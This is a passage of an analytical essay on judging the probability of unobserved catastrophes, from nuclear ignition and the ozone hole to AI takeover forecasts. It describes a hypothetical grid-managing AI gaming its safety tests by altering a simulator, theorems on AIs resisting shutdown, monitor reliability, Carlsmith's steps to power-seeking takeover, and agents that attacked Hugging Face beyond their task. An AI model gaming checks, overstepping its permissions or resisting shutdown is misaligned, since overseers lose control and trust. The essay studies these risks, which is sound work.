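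The question came up again in 1975, when a radiation physicist warned of the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The director of Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, answered in a letter to the government, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). The letter describes a computer calculation for a 375-megaton explosion, several times larger than any bomb ever tested. Even though the calculation assumed that reactions happened far more readily than measured, they died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A model of the sea with more than 100 times its real concentration of deuterium (heavy hydrogen, which fuses relatively easily) did not ignite either.

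Two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, later calculated that igniting an ocean would require 20 times as much deuterium as real oceans contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons. These figures are more reassuring than a statement that the danger is negligible, because readers can see how far the real world is from the conditions for disaster.

### Castle Bravo

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons but got 15 (Nielsen 2026, *Which Future?*). Unexpected fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

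The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and both produced tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers had expected this from lithium-6 but thought lithium-7 would do nothing. They understood the physics well enough to build a working hydrogen bomb but still left out a reaction that more than doubled its power.

The 1946 report could have contained a similar mistake. If its figure for the energy gained from fusion had been too low by the same factor of 2.5, the true safety factor at the most dangerous temperature would have been about 0.6, meaning that gains would have exceeded losses. The conclusion would probably still have held, because of the second kind of energy loss and because heating enough air was impossible.

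The two calculations also had different purposes. Castle Bravo's designers wanted the most accurate figure they could get, so an error in either direction was a failure. The 1946 report only had to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so an overestimate of how readily nitrogen fuses was acceptable. But overestimating the known reactions does not guard against an unknown one. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the report left out the reaction in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. This reaction could not ignite the air, but by the 1960s bomb tests had roughly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the atmosphere.

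### The ozone hole

Theory can also reveal a danger before anyone observes it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would thin the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then take part in two reactions:

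Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to destroy another. One atom can destroy many thousands of molecules before something removes it. Chemists could study these reactions in a laboratory without damaging the ozone layer.

The size of the global ozone loss was harder to calculate. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of the eventual loss rose from about 7% in 1976 to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 2–4% by 1984. In 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

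The calculations had missed this because they included only reactions between gases. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is normally held in compounds that do not attack ozone. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere during the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions on the surfaces of their particles turn these compounds into a form of chlorine that sunlight breaks apart in spring. Molina and Rowland were right that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, but nobody's calculations had predicted where and when the worst damage would occur, or how severe it would be.

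The omission made the danger look smaller than it was. Anyone who took the estimate of 2% to 4% as the worst case would have been badly wrong a year later. An incomplete theory can be good evidence that a danger exists without reliably showing how large it is.

### Mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the case against making one rests almost entirely on theory. Many of the molecules of life have two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to build a mirror bacterium, warned in *Science* that one could be extremely dangerous.

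They reasoned that immune systems recognize and destroy bacteria largely using molecules that fit one another, and many of these would not fit mirror molecules. For example, immune cells normally cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to other cells, but their enzymes cannot readily cut mirror proteins. The viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble attacking mirror bacteria. If a mirror bacterium could find enough food, it might infect many kinds of animals and plants and spread with little to stop it.

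Food is one of the weaker points in the argument, because a mirror bacterium could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on these alone. It is harder to judge whether a mirror bacterium could grow fast enough inside an animal. Some immune defences might also work against it, since not all of them depend on handedness.

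Some biologists thought it was too early to restrict research on mirror cells, which nobody could build for a decade or more. Others worried that restrictions would spread to mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues asked scientists not to create the cells unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, but they did not want to stop research on the molecules. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. At scientific meetings that year, researchers debated which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits.

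This case is weaker than the one against atmospheric ignition, because nobody can reduce an immune system or an ecosystem to a single balance of gains and losses. But researchers can test parts of it safely. They can expose immune cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce, and measure how fast ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If mirror proteins provoked strong immune responses, or if the bacteria barely grew, the danger would look smaller.

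### When the calculation itself may be wrong

An expert who calculates a very small risk is giving the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that the argument could rest on a mistaken theory, apply a good theory badly or contain an arithmetic error. If the chance of such a flaw is much larger than the calculated risk, the calculation provides little information about the true risk.

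Suppose an argument puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but one in every 1,000 arguments of this quality is flawed. Suppose also that the risk is one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed. Now imagine a billion situations like this one. The argument is sound in 999 million of them, which produce about one disaster. It is flawed in the other million, which produce about 1,000 disasters. The total is about 1,001 disasters in a billion situations, or roughly one in a million. In general,

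P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

The overall risk in this example is 1,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Checking the argument for mistakes would therefore help far more than making the calculation more precise.

The correction can work in the other direction too. The table includes an argument that gives a 90% chance of disaster.

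| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 92.5% |

Someone who thinks this argument has an even chance of being flawed, and who would put the danger at 5% without it, should lower the estimate from 90% to 47.5%. The bottom row shows that doubting an argument for danger does not always lower the estimate, since there may be other good reasons to expect disaster.

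The risk if the argument is flawed is often the hardest number to choose. It should be roughly the risk a person would estimate without the argument, with some allowance for what the flaw might be. The formula therefore gives no support to the invented prophecy about the thousandth visitor to the Moon. An argument that the visit is safe might contain a mistake, but people would have no reason to fear the visit even without that argument.

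The chance of a flaw is also hard to estimate. People can look at how often similar calculations have been wrong, but they have to use calculations whose failure they could survive, such as the one for Castle Bravo, because no such record can include a fatal mistake.

A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Batzel noted that some stars have held very hot nitrogen for billions of years, yet astronomers have seen no sign that it fuses unusually easily. This supports the conclusion about the atmosphere without relying on the 1946 calculation. But two arguments that rely on the same physics may both be wrong, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs often failed on the same inputs.

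An extremely small risk estimate is justified only if the argument behind it is almost certainly sound. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that the collider physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the risk were one in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the chance of a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁷ to justify such a figure, and nobody can be that sure of an argument.

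### A theorem about AI objectives

A theory of AI catastrophe would need to predict what goals training produces and what a very capable system would do with them. Researchers have general arguments about goals, some mathematical results, and experiments in which models cheat or misbehave. They lack measured quantities from which to calculate the outcome, like those physicists used to calculate whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere.

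*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) contains one of the clearest mathematical results. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they give an AI a simplified objective. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's real preferences an objective must contain for a perfect optimizer to be safe, if the objective rewards outcomes regardless of how the AI brings them about.

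In one example, a utility company has an AI manage the software that runs its power grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the AI loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. An incompetent AI would probably do little harm, but this one makes a huge blackout much more likely. The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it could not list every possible trick in advance.

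The theorem measures how good an outcome is by people's real preferences, on a scale from −1 to 1. Let *v* be the lowest average value that counts as safe, and let *u* be slightly more than the average value a perfect optimizer would produce by pursuing an arbitrary objective. Let *p* be the probability that a fully informed AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to bring about. Under the theorem's assumptions, a safe objective must contain at least this many bits of information about people's preferences:

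(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))]

The part in square brackets is large when an arbitrary objective would almost always lead to terrible results. The factor 1/*p* is there because any one safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the AI needs to be told about many.

Suppose *v* is 0.5 and *u* is 0.001. The part in brackets is then about 4 bits. If *p* is one in a million, a safe objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the length of a novel. If *p* is one in a trillion, it needs at least half a terabyte. The theorem does not show by itself that a safe objective is out of reach. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far larger, but their conclusion depends on rough guesses that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes.

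The result also depends on the assumptions. In the main theorem, the AI can infer nothing about any other outcome, however similar, from knowing that one is good. A second version allows groups of equally good outcomes, but the AI still can't infer anything about one group from knowing about another. In that version, *p* is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. If developers could identify one broad group of safe outcomes that the AI could nearly always reach, the minimum would shrink to a few bits and the theorem would no longer give much reason to expect disaster.

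The theorem applies to an objective fixed before the AI learns about its environment, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the objective later could help. They also prove that if developers limit how hard an AI optimizes, even a very imperfect objective can lead to better results than no AI at all. They acknowledge that companies usually stop training and then release a model that no longer explicitly optimizes anything. They leave open, for future work, whether such a model would act as if it were still pursuing an objective. Their definition of catastrophe covers any average result below the safety threshold, which could be far less serious than the end of civilization.

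### From wanting power to taking over

Another argument is that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek power, because power is useful for so many things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power may be useful but denies that the leading versions of this argument show AIs would seize enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To predict a catastrophe, people have to show that an AI would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would take control from humanity permanently.

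Thorstad examines a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which suggests that AIs would tend to resist being switched off. In a simple version, an AI can either shut down permanently or stay on in whichever of two other states it prefers. There are six ways to assign three different rewards to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so most of these reward functions favour staying on. With 99 other states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only 1% of the possible assignments.

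Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland, in which an AI, instead of shutting down, can enter a huge set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, but can never leave the set. If there are enough of these states, the same reasoning shows that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can avoid the danger by telling AIs about Dreamland, or counting reward functions is a poor way to predict what an AI will do.

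The second answer seems right, because training does not set goals by shuffling rewards at random. Thorstad offers the analogy of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values the person places on those two acts would produce a robber, but that does not mean the person came close to being one. Giving the person more crimes to choose from wouldn't make a robbery much more likely either.

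The same objection applies in part to Marklund and colleagues, who also treat the value of each outcome, or group of outcomes, as a separate random draw. But their result is harder to dismiss because it accounts for how much developers tell the AI about what people want.

Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that modern language models understand morality too well to make gross mistakes about their goals. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can identify what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what it would do. Many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized that the attack was outside their task and carried on anyway. Thorstad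 could fairly answer that cheating on a test is much less extreme than overthrowing humanity.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers could replace some of these assumptions with measurements if they could identify a model's goals by examining its internal workings. Identifying goals this way is one aim of interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their behaviour. The Oak Ridge experiments were useful because nitrogen nuclei behave the same way in an accelerator as in the air. A reliable method of reading a model's goals might provide similarly useful measurements for AI, especially if it also worked on models that were hiding their goals.

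Nobody has such a method yet. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that the company's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team has had more success with tools that turn a model's internal activity into readable text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

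A partial method can still provide evidence. If a monitor catches 80% of dangerous plans and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, an alarm is 80 times as likely when the plan is dangerous as when it is harmless. Silence is about five times as likely when the plan is harmless as when it is dangerous, so it is much weaker evidence of safety than an alarm is of danger. To measure these rates, researchers need models whose plans they already know, and a monitor that works on those models may miss a kind of plan that nobody thought to include.

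## Expert forecasts of unobserved catastrophes

When nobody can count past cases of a danger or calculate its probability, people often ask experts for a number. For AI, this number is nicknamed p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cautions that there is no scientific way to determine it, and that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilization. People can check weather forecasters' probabilities by comparing thousands of forecasts with the weather that followed, but they cannot check forecasts of extinction this way.

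### Why nobody can score them

A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance. She can expect a score of 0.16 if she reports 20% and 0.20 if she reports zero, so she does better by reporting what she believes.

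A forecaster who predicts the probability of human extinction can receive a score only if it doesn't happen. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 20% would then score 0.04 and a forecast of zero would score a perfect 0, so her best strategy is to report zero whatever she believes.

Market prices can't be used to estimate the risk of human extinction either. A contract that pays $100 if humanity dies out is worthless even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody could collect. A contract that pays $100 if humanity survives should sell for about the price of a safe bond, however likely extinction is, because it fails to pay only if its buyers are dead and have no use for the money.

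A bet on the end of the world can work if the pessimist receives the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. But such a bet is also a loan, in this case at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and many people would borrow at that rate even if they had no fear of AI.

Suppose safe loans pay 3% a year above inflation, so that $100 grows to $134 in ten years. A borrower who sees a 10% chance that nobody will be left to collect the debt should be willing to promise up to $149, or 4.1% a year. If the borrower puts the chance at 1%, the highest acceptable rate is 3.1%. Lenders may add more than this one-point difference to cover the risk of default, so it is hard to infer small probabilities from the terms of such bets.

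### Predicting the other forecasters

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Organizers divide people with good forecasting records into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to work hard and answer honestly, their best way to match its median is to do the same.

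Forecasters could also match each other's answers by all putting in little effort. In one of the paper's examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too to win the prize. This assumes that people who do the work expect each other to reach the same answer.

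Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who forecast outcomes such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices for the end of that month. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. A third group could win prizes only by lottery.

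| Group | Median error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes by lottery | −0.34 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 |

On this measure, people who tried to match the panel did as well as people who tried to match reality. They did slightly worse on a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people said they were.

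The result is encouraging for questions about next month, but the superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for accuracy, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts that would be checked against real events. No group's forecasts of extinction can be checked this way. Reciprocal scoring then rewards people for knowing what others think, even if everyone is wrong.

### The tournament of 2022

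The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, used this method in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other sources. They began alone, then worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and revised their forecasts. They could win money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organizers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030.

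The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The two groups differed most over AI. The table uses figures from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
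|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes's rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when any embarrassment from being wrong is far off. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

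Participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower risks. The median chance of extinction by AI this century was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These lower figures would favour the sceptics if people who predict their colleagues well also predict the far future well, but nobody knows whether they do. Hadshar adds that superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they form a small community and have discussed forecasts with each other for years.

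The experts were not a typical sample of their professions either. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about existential risk is common in that movement. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another comment cites a survey in which members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in …") instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but the institute had not tested whether the wording affects them too.

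### How the AI forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's questions were about the next few years, and by September 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models, and to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

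| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

These four results are far from independent, because general progress in language models would raise all four scores. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is probably much closer to the figures in the last column.

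The experts' advantage also did not extend to other subjects. Both groups expected too much progress in making hydrogen with renewable electricity and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. The experts may have been more accurate about AI only because they expect technology in general to advance quickly. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change.

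Most importantly for extinction forecasts, people who did well on these questions were about as worried about the long run as people who did badly, with all correlations close to zero.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer new questions every month. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics.

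Superforecasters no longer expect much slower AI progress than experts do. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster now expects artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work) by 2047 and the median expert by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society about twice as much as experts did.

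The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's May–June 2026 survey. The median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12% from 2022, because the panel has different members and the question now specifies the speed of progress. The survey also produced a forecast that people will be able to check. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

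### What would change people's minds

Although nobody can score the forecasts of catastrophe themselves, forecasters can look for earlier events that would show who is right. In spring 2023 the institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to spend eight weeks looking for such events. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Some of the worried participants said they had changed their estimates because governments and the public were paying more attention to AI, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

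One of the questions expected to narrow the disagreement most was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and concerned participants would become less worried if it was no. But the participants' answers implied that learning the result would, on average, shrink the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and concerned participant pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

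Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative question with a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. A yes would raise her estimate to about 3.4%, and a no would lower it to about 0.4%. Even though a yes would more than triple her estimate, it would still be far below 20%.

The two sides agreed more than one would guess from these numbers. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many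 steps, while the worried group reasoned from the harm that humans have done to less intelligent species.

The sceptics ask for demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which is much more reasonable than demanding to see the catastrophe itself. The break-in at Hugging Face gave them part of what they asked for, though no public evidence shows that the agents copied themselves elsewhere.

### The case against using the numbers

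The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of these estimates. They accept that forecasting the risk may be worthwhile as research, but they argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions on people to those who disagree. They see only three ways to justify a probability.

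One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases, as car insurers do. For AI, forecasters have used cases such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, which Narayanan and Kapoor think are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting deaths from AI so far would not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal expects this to give a very low estimate that applies only to the AI that exists now.

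Forecasters can also calculate the probability of an unobserved catastrophe from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters can break an AI scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities of the steps, as Carlsmith has done, but without a tested theory they still have to judge each probability.

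The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record, but forecasters who greatly exaggerate tiny risks can have excellent records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that he never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet someone would have to check about a trillion forecasts to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference from their Brier scores.

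AI forecasters do not solve this problem, whether or not they match superforecasters, because their records are based on events that people live to check. The institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best models now do about as well as superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024.

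Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the estimates are "feelings dressed up as numbers". Their objection to the estimates' precision is persuasive, since nobody has grounds to insist on 3% instead of 1%. They also suggest that if any forecasters are given weight, superforecasters should get more than AI experts, because generalists have often beaten specialists. In results that came out a year later, however, the experts did better on AI.

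Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also counts against low estimates, because a person who puts the risk at one in a million has no similar cases, tested theory or relevant record either. They reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom, so they discuss only the reasons why estimates might be too high. That is a political principle, and it does not reduce the danger.

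### Declining to give a number

A government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. Officials who compare costs and benefits don't need an exact figure, but their decision to adopt or reject the rule implies a judgment about whether the chance is above 0.2%, even if they never mention a probability.

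Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader, Aryeh Englander, replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends stating probabilities even for rare and unique events. Hickman works for Metaculus, a forecasting website. Numbers have the advantage of making disagreements visible. Two officials who both call a catastrophe "unlikely" may seem to agree when one means 10% and the other 0.01%.

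### What agreement and disagreement show

Agreement among experts is strong evidence if they reached their views separately and from different information. If 50 researchers are worried because they all read the same book, their agreement adds little to the book's argument. People who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers, so a survey of AI safety researchers will find high estimates whether or not the danger is real. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war as well. This suggests their estimates partly reflect a general view of how dangerous the world is.

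Wide disagreement among careful forecasters shows that the available evidence doesn't settle the question. It is also evidence that many of them are badly wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. Averaging the forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because the result depends on the kind of average. The 2023 study's two medians were 20% and 0.12%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining very different probabilities, is about 1.5%.

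A sceptic who takes the disagreement seriously should still give the danger some weight. Suppose she thinks there is a 95% chance that 0.12% is the right estimate and a 5% chance that 20% is. Her overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.12% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

which is about nine times the sceptics' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the view she thinks is probably mistaken. The same sum would work for the invented prophecy about the Moon, if anyone gave it a 5% chance of being right. The AI experts have a better claim to that 5%, because they came closer than the superforecasters on how fast AI would improve. That record covers only what AI can do, and the two sides disagree at least as much about what it would do to people.

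## How evidence for one step bears on a whole scenario

Nobody can watch a civilization-ending catastrophe in advance, but people can sometimes watch one of the steps that would lead to it. How much this tells them about the catastrophe depends on the other steps. If a scenario needs A, B and C to happen in turn, then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The chance that a fire reaches the attic is tiny on an ordinary night but large once the floor below is burning, and the larger figure belongs in the product.

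### Six steps to a takeover

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. These are the "advanced planners" in the table.

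| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product | Total if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build advanced planners at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that look attractive but would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% | 12.8% |
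| 4. Some that people deploy do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the steps multiply to about 5%, but he considered them rough. When he tried low and high values, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

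The last column shows how little proving a single step raises the total. If someone proved that people will be able to build advanced planners, the total would rise only from about 5% to about 8%, because the proof would remove a 35% doubt and leave the others in place. News that AI is becoming more capable bears mainly on this first step, so on these figures it cannot by itself turn a 5% estimate into a 50% one. Even if the first four steps had all happened, and AI had already done damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, the remaining two steps would put the total at 38%.

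Evidence against a step has no such limit, because showing that any one of the six steps is false would bring the probability of this particular scenario to zero.

### When support for a step lowers the total

The last column assumes that confirming one step does not change the probabilities of the other steps. If it does, evidence for one step can make the whole scenario less likely.

One scenario has two steps: companies deploy AI systems that would seize control if they could, and people fail to stop those systems. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely ways the coming decades could go, and in 250 of them people catch early AI systems making clumsy attempts to gain power.

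| | All cases | Attempts come to light | No attempts come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 1,000 | 250 | 750 |
| First step happens | 500 (50%) | 200 (80%) | 300 (40%) |
| Second step happens too | 300 (60% of 500) | 60 (30% of 200) | 240 (80% of 300) |
| Probability of the whole scenario | 30% | 24% | 32% |

Catching the attempts raises the probability of the first step from 0.5 to 0.8. It also alerts people, so the chance that they fail to stop the AIs falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the probability of the whole scenario drops from 0.30 to 0.24. In the right-hand column, a quiet period makes the first step less likely but the whole scenario slightly more likely, because nobody has prepared for the dangerous systems that remain.

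The figures are invented, but Carlsmith expects a process of this kind. He thinks people will see a good number of smaller failures before any very damaging one, which is one of his main reasons for giving the fourth step only 65%. A frightening failure could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans on some kinds of system. He cites the precedent of nuclear power, which the United States and other countries used much less after several well-known accidents. Some of the worried forecasters in the 2023 study of AI risk lowered their estimates for a similar reason.

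People might also fail to respond, or respond badly. Carlsmith points out that very fast progress would leave little time to learn from failures. Safer methods might be more expensive or perform worse, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. Some AIs might behave well for years after release because an open bid for power is not yet worth the risk. Failure to respond also has a nuclear precedent. After a valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977, the reactor's designer did not warn the operators at Three Mile Island.

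The same incident can raise or lower the probability of a catastrophe, depending on how people respond. Suppose an incident raises the probability of Carlsmith's third step from 40% to 60%. If nobody responds, the probability of catastrophe rises from 5.1% to 7.7%. If people respond in a way that cuts the fifth step from 40% to 25%, the total falls to 4.8%. The break-in at Hugging Face made it more believable that AI agents will do harmful things their developers didn't intend, but members of Congress also introduced a bill on AI the same month. Someone who cites the break-in as evidence of catastrophe needs a view about whether responses like that will work.

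### Mistakes in the multiplication

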